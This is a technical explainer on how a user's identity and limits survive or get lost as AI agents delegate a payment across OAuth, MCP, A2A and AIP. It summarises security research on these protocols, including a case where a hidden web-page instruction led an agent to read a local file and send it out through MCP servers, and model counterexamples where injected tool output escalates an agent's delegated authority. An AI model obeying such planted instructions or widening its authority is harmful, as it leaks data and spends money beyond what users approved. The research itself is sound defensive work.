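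When the agent acts only as itself, the log leaves out Ana. The payment service then has no basis for applying her 500-euro limit and relies on the agent's standing permission to make payments, as the operating system did with Hardy's compiler. This suits jobs the checking company does for itself, such as paying its own bills, but not Ana's errand.

South reported in 2025 that agents often act in a way that services cannot distinguish from their users, and recommends explicit delegation instead.

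### Exchanging a token at each hop

Suppose for now that Ana's company, the checking agent and the payment tool all rely on one authorisation server. Before the checking agent can pay, its harness exchanges the token that came with the assistant's request:

1. The harness authenticates to the authorisation server as the checking agent. If the server skipped this check, anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others.
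2. The harness sends the assistant's token as the "subject token", which identifies Ana, and adds an "actor token", which identifies the checking agent. It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ana. Her token can contain a field, "may_act", that names who is allowed to.
4. The server issues a new token for the payment tool, with Ana as the subject and the checking agent as the actor.
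5. The harness presents the new token to the payment tool.

The assistant has already gone through the same steps to call the checking agent. Without the issuer, the expiry time and the signature, the tokens for the whole errand would look like this:

```
Ana to assistant
{ "sub": "ana", "aud": "assistant", "scope": "pay_invoice" }

Assistant to checking agent
{ "sub": "ana", "aud": "checking_agent", "scope": "pay_invoice",
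  "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }

Checking agent to payment tool
{ "sub": "ana", "aud": "payment_tool", "scope": "pay_invoice",
  "act": { "sub": "checking_agent",
           "act": { "sub": "assistant" } } }
```

The main "sub" field identifies the subject, who is Ana throughout. The "aud" field identifies the audience, the one service that should accept the token, and "act" identifies the actor. In the token for the payment tool, the outer "act" identifies the checking agent, which makes the current request, and the inner "act" identifies the assistant, which acted before it.

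Because the harness handles the tokens, the payment tool would receive Ana's name even if a summariser deleted every mention of her from the checking agent's conversation.

But a company can follow the standard and still lose track of the agents. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without one produces an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends an actor token, the authorisation server decides under its own policy whether the new token names both the user and the agent.

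A careless request can also produce a token that allows too much. If a program asks for several permissions at several services in one request, the token covers every permission at every service. For example, if the checking agent asked in one request to read the supplier register and write to the payment tool, it would also be asking to write to the register. The server may refuse, but separate requests are safer.

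### Why the payment tool must ignore earlier actors

A service that receives such a token may base its decision on the main fields, including Ana's identity, and on the current actor. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions".

Suppose the payment company learned that the assistant's software had a serious flaw. The payment tool could record that the assistant had taken part, but under the standard it could not refuse the payment for that reason. The authorisation server would have to stop issuing tokens to the assistant. The rule also prevents a tool from accepting a doubtful agent because a trusted one appears earlier in the chain.

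Under the working definition, Ana's and the checking agent's identities can survive this exchange, but the assistant's cannot. This is because the payment tool is not allowed to act on the assistant's name, even though the name arrives intact and the signature covers it.

The history also doesn't show the payment tool what each agent had permission to do, because an "act" field identifies an agent but the standard excludes expiry times and audiences from it. The agents don't sign their own entries. The authorisation server writes the whole list, and the payment tool relies on the server to have written it correctly.

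Two individual drafts from April 2026, neither an approved standard, propose improvements to the record. RFC 8693 doesn't specify how to preserve and validate the path across successive token exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses OAuth's lack of a consistent way to represent actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is.

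### One token for a whole transaction

The tokens above do not contain Ana's limit of 500 euros. OAuth's "scope" field holds a list of strings whose meaning each service defines, and "pay_invoice" specifies neither the amount nor the payee.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on a token with room for such details. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a system for programs within one trust domain, meaning a group of systems under common security rules, such as one company's network:

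1. A request arrives at the company's entrance with an ordinary credential, such as an OAuth access token.
2. The entrance sends the credential and the details of the request to a transaction token service. Each trust domain has exactly one.
3. The service issues a signed token with a unique transaction number, the principal, the purpose and the details that must stay the same.
4. Each program in the chain checks the signature, the expiry time and the trust domain, and passes the token on exactly as it received it.

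The draft gives the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, with the action, the share and the quantity stored in a field for fixed details. If Ana's company ran every agent itself, that field could hold the invoice number, the 500-euro limit and the approved account number. A program that compared the payment with this field would detect that the account number from the supplier's page didn't match the approved one.

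The draft does not require that comparison. It requires the payment tool to check that the token is valid, but leaves the tool to determine whether the token authorises the payment.

A token that passes through the chain unchanged cannot identify agents that join later. It identifies the principal and the program that requested the token, which in the errand might be the company's entrance or the assistant. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from Amazon, adds one field for the agent performing the action (the actor) and another for the person or system that initiated it (the principal).

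Transaction tokens are also meant to expire within minutes. An attacker who copies one can reuse it until it expires, unless each program records the transaction numbers it has received, which is difficult when several copies of a program share no memory. If Ana's errand took most of the hour she allowed, the company would need to issue more tokens to finish it.

The working group has reached consensus on revision 11, dated 30 July 2026, and plans to submit it for approval in December 2026. But approval would not help with Ana's errand, because the checking agent belongs to another company and systems outside the trust domain are not allowed to accept the token.

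### Crossing a company boundary

The checking company has its own authorisation server, and its systems have no reason to accept a token from anyone else's. That server therefore has to issue the next token, on the strength of a statement from Ana's company. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing OAuth standards for this purpose:

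1. The assistant finds the address of the checking company's authorisation server.
2. It sends the token it holds to its own company's authorisation server and asks for a grant, a signed statement addressed to the checking company's server.
3. Its own server returns the grant. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the checking company's server.
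5. That server verifies the signature with a public key that it already associates with Ana's company, identifies Ana, and issues an access token.
6. The assistant uses the access token to call the checking agent.

The method works only if the two companies already trust each other's servers, usually because they have exchanged keys. The checking company's server must also refuse any request whose subject it cannot identify. Companies that have never dealt with each other therefore cannot use the method, even if their agents have found each other through an Agent Card.

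Either server may add, change or remove fields. Some changes are necessary because the same person often has different identifiers at different companies. For example, "johndoe@a.example" at one company may be "doe.john@b.example" at the other. Ana might therefore appear in the payment service's log as a customer number, and an investigator would need the records that link this number to her.

Other changes protect privacy. The draft describes a bank that passes a customer's transaction limit of 10,000 dollars to a payment company but withholds the account type. A server could likewise pass on Ana's 500-euro limit and leave out her job title. The draft does not define which of these details the token must contain or how to write them, so the server could also remove the limit or the list of earlier agents. The draft says only that both sides should agree on what the fields mean and apply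 consistent access rules.

If the payment service belongs to a third company, the checking agent has to repeat the procedure with its own authorisation server and the payment company's. The payment company then verifies a signature from the checking company, not Ana's company. It can be certain that the checking company vouches for Ana, but it has to trust that company about who she is and whether she asked for anything, and the checking company in turn relies on Ana's company.

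The draft also recommends that each grant name a single authorisation server, because otherwise the checking company's server could present the assistant's grant to a third company. Anyone who obtains a grant may be able to present it, so short lifetimes and single use give further protection.

This work is further along than transaction tokens. By autumn 2026, its revision 17 had reached the final editing queue, but the IETF had not yet published it as a standard. A more recent individual proposal, *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026), would require a new grant at every boundary between companies. Inside one company, where the user's identifier stays the same, agents could still use tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting a server.

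South similarly judged that OAuth works well for agents within one trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross domains or continue on their own. The draft on identity chaining supplies a common procedure for crossing domains, but not the agreements between companies.

### What MCP's current rules require

The payment tool is an MCP server, so MCP's authorisation rules apply to the checking agent's call to it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Software that supports authorisation and communicates over HTTP should follow the rules. Software that uses MCP's other standard connection, to a program on the same computer, should take its credentials from its local environment instead.

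The rules contain two requirements on the audience of a token and a prohibition on forwarding one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification:

- a client must state, in a "resource" field, which server it wants a token for;
- a server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it;
- a server must not pass a token it has received on to another service.

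These rules limit the damage from a stolen or misused token. If the checking agent sent the payment tool the token it had received from the assistant, the tool would have to reject it, because the token's audience is "checking_agent". If the tool needed to call a bank, it could not forward the checking agent's token and would need a separate one. The protection works only if the authorisation server can bind a token to its audience and, according to the specification, some servers may not support this yet.

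The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already required the resource field. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has an interest in finding such gaps, reports that developers still often omit both the field and the server's check.

*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* lists the main July 2026 changes to MCP. Client programs have a new preferred method of identifying themselves, and authorisation responses now identify the server that issued them, which the client verifies. Both changes make it harder to confuse one program or server with another, but neither passes Ana's name any further along the delegation chain.

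The ban on forwarding tokens can remove Ana's identity from the chain. Copying her token from service to service was unsafe, but it kept her name. A developer can follow the rule and still keep her name by exchanging the token at each step, but if the developer instead gives the server its own credential, which the rule also allows, her name doesn't reach the next service. South noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the next service, and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

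The specification also advises clients to request only the permissions they need and to ask for more when a task requires them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application, and may span several organisations. A narrow permission limits what the checking agent can do at the payment tool, but it does not show that Ana made the request.

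### The gap in A2A

A2A has the equivalent problem between agents. Lotfi and colleagues searched the version 1.0.0 specification systematically for gaps and found that it authenticates one hop at a time. They used language models to turn the specification's text into 929 short statements, from which they built a state machine with 37 states (the conditions an exchange between agents can be in) and 76 transitions (the steps from one condition to another). A model then searched the state machine for missing protections, and automated checks tried to disprove each candidate.

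The analysis assumes that every party follows all the specification's requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. It also assumes that an attacker can send only messages that the protocol permits. Any remaining weakness is therefore in the specification itself, and implementing the specification carefully would not remove it.

Five searches produced 17 candidates, and the automated checks rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 and removed one duplicate. They confirmed 11 of the remaining 15, a precision of 73.3%, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the problem.

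They also report an F1 score of 84.6%, but this is less informative than it looks. With a precision of 11/15, it is possible only if recall, the share of all real flaws that the search found, was 100%:

2 × (11/15) × 1 / (11/15 + 1) = 0.846

Nobody has an independent list of A2A's flaws, so recall here means only that the checks kept every real flaw among the candidates, and the specification may have others. No outside experts judged the findings. The state machine appears to have helped, because Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine flaws from the specification alone, and all nine failed the same checks.

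Two of the 11 findings concern how agents find each other, one concerns how a task starts, four concern how it is carried out, and four concern interruptions, when an agent stops to ask for information or a credential. The loss of identity is in the last group.

Suppose the checking agent hands part of its work to another agent, which needs a credential and enters the AUTH_REQUIRED state. The signal passes back along the chain to Ana's assistant, but A2A gives the signal no field to identify the principal, the chain of agents or the agent that needs the credential. Ana would see a request that appeared to come from her assistant. The organisation that issues the credential would have no more information than she did, so neither could judge whether the request was legitimate. A2A also has no way to ensure that only the agent that needed the credential can use it.

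Whether this is a flaw or work left to developers depends partly on definitions. Lotfi and colleagues count a missing mechanism as a flaw even when the specification vaguely leaves it to developers. A company could add token exchange to its own A2A systems and carry Ana's name in the transport headers, but every company in the chain would have to do the same in a compatible way. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want the protocol to define the mechanism.

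The proposed remedy is a signed token that names the originator and the agents in the chain, such as one produced by token exchange. A2A would carry this token in a core field or a standard extension, and every AUTH_REQUIRED signal would have to include it. Credentials would work only at the intended service and only for a program that could prove it held a particular cryptographic key, so an intermediate agent could not reuse them.

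Lotfi and colleagues tested the idea with a formal model of a delegation chain. The model violated the security property with only A2A's existing protections and satisfied it once they added the signed token. They have not yet assessed whether the official A2A software could adopt the change without breaking existing systems.

They reported the identity gap to A2A's maintainers, along with a second serious finding about who may use a shared conversation. The protocol's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on the specification. They do not say whether the committee accepts the proposed remedy or when a revised version might appear.

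## What is lost when a request moves from one agent protocol to another?

Even if A2A adopted that remedy, the signed token would carry Ana's name only as far as the checking agent. The payment tool accepts MCP calls, so the checking agent's software has to act as a bridge between the two protocols. Their fields differ, so the bridge has to handle every label that has no counterpart in the other protocol.

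### Translating the invoice request

The assistant's message to the checking agent might look like this:

```
A2A-Version: 1.0
A2A-Extensions: payment-labels/v1
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_FOR_CHECKING_AGENT

{ "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Check invoice 2207 and pay it. Ana approved up to 500 euros until 15:00." }],
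    "metadata": {
      "payment-labels/v1": {
        "principal": "ana", "limit": 500, "expires": "15:00",
        "account_source": "invoice 2207" } } } }
```

The layout follows Ghumare's examples for version 1.0, with optional fields from Google Cloud's documentation. "payment-labels/v1" is a made-up extension that holds the labels Ana's company wants to send. A real extension would have a web address as its name.

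The checking agent's model decides to pay 480 euros, and the harness issues an MCP call. Its layout follows a sample that the Agentic AI Foundation published for the July 2026 specification:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice
Authorization: Bearer NEW_TOKEN_FOR_PAYMENT_TOOL

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
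    "arguments": { "invoice": "2207", "amount": 480, "account": "..." },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "checking-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

Comparing the two field by field gives the following result:

| In the A2A request | Place in the MCP call | Outcome |
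|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | Tool name and arguments | Has a destination, but a model writes the new content |
| Token in the header | Authorization header | Has a destination, but the bridge needs a new token |
| Message, conversation and task numbers | Tracing keys or a custom key in "_meta" | Optional metadata only |
| Ana's name in the extension | Custom key in "_meta" | Optional metadata only |
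| Limit and expiry time | Custom key in "_meta", unless the tool has parameters for them | Optional metadata only |
| Source of the account number | Custom key in "_meta" | Optional metadata only |
| Role ("ROLE_USER") | None | No destination |
| Name of the assistant's software | None, because "clientInfo" now names the checking agent | No destination |
| List of requested A2A extensions | None, because MCP has its own extensions | No destination |

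The new token can still identify Ana and the assistant if the checking company exchanges tokens as RFC 8693 describes. Without that exchange, no standard field in the call contains her name.

The request's text loses the most. The payment tool receives an amount and an account number, but not the sentence about Ana's approval. A remark such as "(UNVERIFIED)" can't accompany the number either, because the account argument accepts only an account number.

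The payment company could add a parameter called "approved_limit" to its tool, but a model normally fills in a tool's arguments, so it could write 5,000 instead of 500. To prevent this, the harness would have to overwrite the model's value with the one from the A2A message. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol also lets a tool specify which parameters are copied into HTTP headers, according to the protocol's list of changes. A gateway could then read the limit without opening the message body, but the copy would be no more reliable than the original argument.

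The harness writes custom keys in "_meta", so a label stored there doesn't pass through the model. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for coding agents, describes MCP's naming convention for these keys, which start with a reversed domain name, as in "com.example/principal". A payment tool that doesn't support the key can still make the payment without reading it. The label would then arrive intact but fail the working definition, because the tool neither checks nor acts on it.

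The numbers that identify a message are easier to carry between protocols. Model Context Protocol documents three "_meta" keys for tracing a request across programs. Developers usually instrument the A2A and MCP layers separately, as Ghumare points out, so an investigator could use these keys to connect the payment with Ana's message only if somebody joins the two records. Even then, the trace would show only that the two calls belong together, not that Ana approved either of them.

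MCP's own request number cannot identify a repeated request, because if the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must send the request again under a new number. The payment tool could therefore receive two differently numbered requests for the same invoice. A2A's message number might reveal the repetition, but MCP has no standard field for it.

A similar problem arises when a tool asks for more information. Since July, MCP tools have done this by returning a result marked "input_required", which the client answers by sending the original request again with the information added. To obtain a credential from Ana, the bridge would have to turn that result into A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state. Lotfi and colleagues found that this state has no field for the principal or for the agent that needs the credential.

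The assistant cannot inspect the MCP call to see what happened to its labels, because A2A hides each agent's tools and plans from the others. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this opacity makes it harder to verify an agent's work and assign liability, and that companies will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

### How an extension can fail without an error

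The A2A message carries Ana's name, the limit, the expiry time and the source of the account number as metadata, whose meaning an extension has to define. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* describes how two agents agree to use one:

1. The checking agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card.
2. The assistant names the extensions it wants in the "A2A-Extensions" header of its request.
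3. The checking agent activates the ones it supports and can ignore the others.
4. The response should list the extensions that the agent activated.

If the checking agent does not support "payment-labels/v1", it still receives a valid message asking it to pay an invoice, so it can pay and report success. The only sign of the missing support is that the extension's name is absent from a response header, which A2A recommends but does not require. The agent may already have paid the invoice by the time the response arrives.

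A2A has a flag that marks an extension as required, but only the receiving agent can set it. If the checking agent marked "payment-labels/v1" as required, it should reject requests that do not use the extension. The assistant has no equivalent way to make the checking agent honour the labels. It can read the checking agent's Agent Card first and withhold the request if the extension is not listed, but a listing does not prove that the checking agent enforces the limit.

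AP2, an A2A extension for buying from agents, offers a partial precedent for payments. Under its specification, merchant agents should mark the extension as required, so a client that cannot use it cannot pay them. This protects the merchant, but Ana's company, as the buyer, needs a guarantee that an agent spending its money will apply its rules.

Upgrades can also switch off an extension. If the assistant moved to "payment-labels/v2", a checking agent that supported only version 1 should ignore the request and must not use version 1 instead. The labels would then disappear without an error unless the assistant requested both versions.

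Extensions to A2A Protocol cannot add fields to its core data structures or values to its fixed lists, so they cannot add "principal" to the role field alongside "user" and "agent". They have to put that information in metadata. Under the guidance, developers should also treat extension data from another party as untrusted input, so the checking agent would still need a way to verify "principal: ana".

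Companies have already defined their own overlapping metadata. Alibaba Cloud's *Protocol extension* puts information about the user, device and location in the message's metadata. Google's *A2A Extensions* mentions a company that uses an extension for identity checks between agents. A bridge would need separate code for each extension before it could pass a user's name to an MCP tool, and the tool would need code to read the result.

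### Missing sources in a production system

Eon, a cloud data company, lost provenance in this way between agents it had built itself. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about a company's data. About twenty of its specialist agents run inside one service, where they call each other as ordinary functions. Eon moved others into separate services and connected them through A2A.

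One of the separate agents might answer, "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week." The main agent received this text but not the query behind it, the table names, the age of the data or the definition of "succeeded". It then presented the number as fact, which gave the number more authority even though the wording of the answer had not changed.

Eon also uses MCP. In Schifter's comparison of the two protocols, an MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, while an agent behind A2A chooses the tables and definitions itself and returns a finished answer. When software passes information from MCP to A2A, it can therefore replace data that an agent could inspect with a sentence that the next agent has to take on trust.

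The team wrote an extension called DataContext that expands the answer's metadata to include the query, the definitions, the sources and their age, a confidence estimate and any restrictions. Users can now open the sources behind a number, and the main agent qualifies its answer according to the age of the oldest source. This resembles the rule in information-flow control that an output is only as trusted as its least trusted input, but it uses age instead of trust.

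DataContext can also fail without an error, this time by design. If the metadata is malformed or uses a newer format, the software discards it and still shows the answer, because Schifter's team found that independently updated agents often disagree about formats. For a business report, an answer without sources may be better than no answer, but a payment tool should refuse to pay if it cannot read the limit.

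The team also had to find its own place for the user's identity, so it put the user's name in "contextId", A2A's conversation ID. The receiving agent extracts the name and reads the data catalogue with the user's own token, so the user's permissions apply. Schifter warns that the method works because Eon controls both agents. Under A2A 1.0, clients should not create this ID themselves unless they understand how the server will process it, and an outside agent would probably treat Eon's ID as a meaningless string.

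Some error messages disappeared too. When a remote agent returned an error with no ordinary content, the agent framework left it out of the main agent's input, so the model answered from whatever information it already had. In the errand, a failed check of the supplier's bank details could disappear in the same way, and the assistant might tell Ana that the invoice was in order. Eon now converts every error into text that the model can read.

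This account comes from one company and gives no measured loss rates. Eon was still using A2A 0.3 when Schifter wrote it in August 2026, but version 1.0 has the same extension mechanism and no dedicated field for the person making the request. Eon's team plans to propose DataContext as a shared extension. It also wants a registry, because it found nowhere to look up what an unfamiliar extension means. A2A's guidance recommends that developers publish an extension's specification at the address that serves as the extension's name, but they might not.

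### Checking pairs of protocols for failures

Eon discovered its losses by running the system. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, instead searched the protocols' specifications for failures that appear only when software connects two of them. Their system, AgentThread, covers MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Client Protocol. It works in five steps:

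1. The researchers collect each protocol's specification, data formats and SDKs, the software kits that developers use to build on it.
2. A partly automated program extracts the rules. It records whom each rule applies to and whether the text says "must", "should" or "may", or leaves the point open.
3. A compiler turns the rules into a TLA+ model of the protocol. If a rule has two readings, the model includes both.
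4. A model checker searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a security requirement. Such a sequence is a counterexample.
5. Where suitable software exists, the researchers replay the counterexample against it.

AgentThread combines the models of two protocols and adds a bridge that moves data from one to the other, for example by turning an MCP tool's output into the input of an A2A task. The bridge has a list of the data, credentials and tools it may use, so a counterexample also identifies the permission that made the failure possible.

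Zheng and colleagues checked eight pairs against 43 security obligations. Thirty-one of these concern attack paths across the boundary, such as whether untrusted text can lead to the use of somebody's authority. The other twelve concern the bridge's own conduct, such as whether it can invent an authentication or hide a record of delegation. The checker found counterexamples to 30 of the 43:

| Pair | Obligations | Obligations with counterexamples | Evidence beyond the model |
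|---|---|---|---|
| MCP with A2A | 9 | 7 | None |
| MCP with another MCP server | 7 | 5 | Tests in running code |
| MCP with Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Inspection of source code and one test in running code |
| A2A with ACP | 5 | 3 | None |
| MCP with ACP | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP with MCP | 4 | 3 | None |
| ANP with A2A | 4 | 3 | None |
| A2A with another A2A system | 4 | 2 | None |

In the main counterexample for MCP with A2A, the bridge between the protocols accepts a malicious tool result and passes it to an A2A agent that coordinates others. The bridge then causes a downstream agent to receive more authority than its original grant allowed. Neither protocol's logs cover the bridge, so no complete record of the change exists.

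In this failure, MCP passes on unfiltered content, and A2A has no rule limiting what an agent may delegate. The extra authority appears only when the bridge connects them. Here the data moves from MCP to A2A, the opposite direction from the payment call. The errand could also move data this way, because the checking agent might read the supplier's page through an MCP tool and then ask another agent for help over A2A. A hostile sentence on the page could lead the checking agent to delegate general authority to pay instead of authority for one payment of up to 500 euros.

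The pairs that included ANP failed even though ANP verifies agents' identities cryptographically and encrypts their messages, because neither measure checks a message's content or limits what its sender may delegate. When the two protocols in a pair had different rules for consent or delegation, the bridge resolved the difference without either side detecting it.

### What was tested in running code

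A counterexample in a model is stronger evidence when real software behaves the same way. Zheng and colleagues ran 80 implementation tests, but only nine involved a connection between systems, and none of those connected MCP with A2A. Four of the nine covered chains of MCP servers, and the other five covered MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, though four of those five only inspected source code or data types. For pairs without a production bridge, they say they checked only models.

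The paper reports that nine of ten "MCP↔A2A" findings also appeared in implementations. These ten seem to be the six findings about MCP alone and the four about A2A alone, since the results for the two SDKs add up to the same totals. They show that both halves of the MCP and A2A model have real weaknesses, but not that a real bridge combines them as the model predicts.

The evidence on chains of MCP servers is stronger. Besides its own tests, the paper describes a case from Snyk Labs, a security research group. An agent fetched a web page through one MCP server. A hidden instruction on the page led it to read a local file through a second server and send the contents out through the first, though each call was valid by itself.

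The figure of 30 out of 43 is not a failure rate, because a counterexample shows that a failure can happen under the model's rules, not how often it happens. The researchers also chose the obligations, many of which go beyond what the protocols promise. They call a failed check a violation only if the specification uses the word "must". MCP's specification requires servers to clean tool outputs, and its SDK did not, so they count that failure as a violation. A2A has no rule against an agent delegating more authority than it received, so they classify that failure as a design gap.

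The models are small. The one for MCP with A2A has two sessions, three agents, three permissions and eight messages, and the search stops after twelve operations. An attack that works with three agents should also work in a larger system that follows the same rules, but the 13 obligations without counterexamples might fail in a longer exchange.

The software has also changed since Zheng and colleagues tested version 1.26.0 of MCP's SDK and version 0.3.25 of A2A's. They cite the November 2025 MCP specification, which still had sessions, so findings that depend on sessions need a new analysis under the July 2026 rules. A2A has moved to version 1.0, and WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) reports that the A2A Java SDK gained a way to authorise tasks for each user. This could stop one user from reading another's task, but the MCP call would still need a place for the 500-euro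 limit.

### Who is responsible for the bridge?

AgentThread also records who has to enforce each security control. Each record lists the rule, the party that the specification names to enforce it, and whether the SDK has code to do so. Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 such records for four of the protocols, leaving out ACP because its project is no longer active.

ANP's check of an agent's identity was the only security control with both a responsible party and working enforcement. In most of the gaps (18 of 32), the specification assigned the duty to somebody but the SDK had no mechanism for it. However, no protocol assigned responsibility for what happens between two protocols, or between two MCP servers in a chain.

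In the errand, A2A's rules cover the message that the checking agent receives, and MCP's rules cover the call that it sends. If the agent drops the 500-euro limit in between, both messages can still be valid, and the maintainers of each protocol could reasonably say that their protocol worked correctly.

The same gap makes failures hard to report and repair. A researcher who finds a bug in one server can tell the people who maintain it. But when a failure depends on a web page, a bridge and a payment tool together, each component may be working as intended, and there may be no maintainer who can fix the whole path.

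Someone can still take responsibility even though the specifications don't assign it. The checking company wrote or chose the bridge, and Ana's company could contractually require the checking company to preserve her limit. Such a contract works for partners who know each other. Agents that find one another through Agent Cards would need a common standard that includes this duty, and a test of whether a bridge fulfils it.

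### A shared mapping or an intermediate format

A standard could start with a few labels that every bridge must preserve. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimal shared mapping of identity, capability and provenance. For the errand, this would mean agreeing which A2A and MCP fields hold the principal, the permission to pay and the source of the account number. The checking company would still write its own bridge, but the payment company would know where to find Ana's limit.

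*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a larger change, in which a gateway would translate every message into a protocol-independent intermediate representation with fields for the task, its context, the agents' capabilities, the state of the exchange and the security policies. The gateway would then use this representation to build a message for the target protocol and check the result.

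The common format needs only N two-way translators to connect N protocols, whereas connecting them directly takes one for each pair, or N(N − 1)/2. The 18 protocols that Yuan and colleagues surveyed would need 18 translators instead of 153.

That saves programming work but does not create fields in the target protocol. Even if the format held Ana's limit exactly, the gateway would still have to put it in MCP's optional metadata, where the payment tool might not read it. Li and colleagues accept that complete interoperability may be impossible because some capabilities and meanings have no equivalent. They also list parsing assisted by language models as a possible technique. If a model interpreted the labels, their survival would again depend on how faithfully the model rewrites text.

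The shared mapping seems the better starting point for payments because it covers fewer labels and companies could adopt it without sending all their messages through a gateway. Both the mapping and the intermediate format would need two further rules: the recipient must reject a payment if it cannot read a required label, and it must be able to verify the label. In both designs, a signature over the original A2A message would not cover the new MCP call, so the bridge would have to pass on a separate signed token.

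Neither proposal comes with published test results. Anbiaee and colleagues measure how often an agent connected to several MCP servers runs a tool from the wrong provider, not whether labels survive between protocols. Li and colleagues describe an architecture and possible uses but do not evaluate the format. They cite a prototype that connects robots and sensors through MCP, but it does not translate requests between MCP and A2A. A useful test would send requests with known labels across a working bridge and count how many labels the recipient could verify and enforce.

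## What would an identity built into the protocols have to contain?

The bridge would have less to translate if Ana's authority travelled in a signed token that it could copy unchanged from the A2A message to the MCP call. Researchers and companies proposed several such tokens in 2025 and 2026. The ways in which labels can fail during the errand suggest six requirements for one:

1. The token names the principal and the agent in a form that the recipient can verify. An agent's owner writes its A2A Agent Card, and many MCP servers check nobody's identity. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, cites a 2025 scan by Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers.
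2. Each agent signs the step in which it passes the task on. With token exchange, the authorisation server writes the whole list of agents, so the payment tool cannot detect a wrong entry.
3. An agent can pass on the permission it received or a narrower one, but never a wider one. In Zheng and colleagues' model of a bridge between MCP and A2A, a downstream agent received more authority than the original grant allowed.
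4. The token works only at one recipient and for one task. MCP already covers the recipient. But A2A has no standard way to bind a credential to a task number, according to AGNTCY, an open project for agent infrastructure, so a token for invoice 2207 might also pay invoice 2208.
5. The token is tied to Ana's original instruction. Any model that rewrites the task can drop one of her conditions, and the payment tool receives only a tool name and arguments.
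6. The recipient rejects a request if it cannot interpret part of the token. Under A2A's current rules, an agent that does not support an extension can ignore Ana's limit and pay anyway.

### The invoice under AIP

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) concentrates on the first three requirements. Its token is a chain of signed blocks. An authority block sets the limits for everything that follows, each agent that hands the task on adds a delegation block, and the last agent can add a completion block that records the result. If AIP's cents stand for euro cents, a shortened token for the errand might look like this:

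```
Block 0 (authority), signed by Ana's company
  identity:  aip:web:buyer.example/ana
  scope:     [tool:pay_invoice, tool:supplier_register]
  budget:    50000      max_depth: 2      expires: 15:00

Block 1 (delegation), signed by the assistant
  delegator: aip:web:buyer.example/assistant
  delegatee: aip:web:checker.example/checking-agent
  scope:     [tool:pay_invoice]
  budget:    48000
  context:   "Check invoice 2207 and pay it"

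Block 2 (completion), signed by the checking agent
  status:    completed
  result_hash: sha256:...      cost: 48000
```

The token travels through the errand in five steps:

1. Ana's company signs block 0, which permits two tools, a maximum of 500 euros and at most two delegations before 15:00.
2. The assistant adds block 1. It removes access to the supplier register and lowers the maximum to the 480 euros on the invoice. AIP requires a reason for every delegation, which goes in the "context" field. The assistant sends the token in the metadata of the A2A task.
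3. The checking agent's harness copies the token into an HTTP header of the MCP call.
4. The payment service looks up the signers' public keys, which their companies publish on their websites, and verifies both signatures. It also checks the tool, the number of delegations, the expiry time and the presence of a reason.
5. After the payment, the checking agent adds block 2. It contains a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the result.

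This improves on the OAuth procedure for crossing company boundaries, in which the payment company has to rely on what the checking company says about Ana. With AIP, the payment company verifies a signature from Ana's company directly, without having to exchange keys with it beforehand. The payment company still has to decide whether "buyer.example" belongs to a customer whose money it may move.

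The published keys are a weak point. Each agent's identity document is signed with the agent's own key, and Prakash argues that this exposes a forged document even if an attacker takes over the website. But the attacker could also replace the key and sign the forged document with the new key. A recipient would notice only if it already knew the old key.

AIP also relies on the payment service to enforce part of Ana's limit. The token's budget is a maximum, not a running balance, so the software that verifies the token does not add up what the agent has spent. If the checking agent paid the 480-euro invoice twice, each payment would be within the limit. Prakash's fields include neither a task number nor the service that should accept the token, so AIP needs extra rules to meet the fourth requirement. Prakash acknowledges that a thief could reuse a copied token until it expires, unless the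 connection prevents this.

AIP only partly meets the sixth requirement. A recipient that supports AIP must reject a token whose policy rules are too advanced for it to evaluate. But a payment service that does not support AIP would probably ignore the unfamiliar header and accept the call based on the call's ordinary credential. The service can declare that it requires AIP, but Ana's company cannot force it to.

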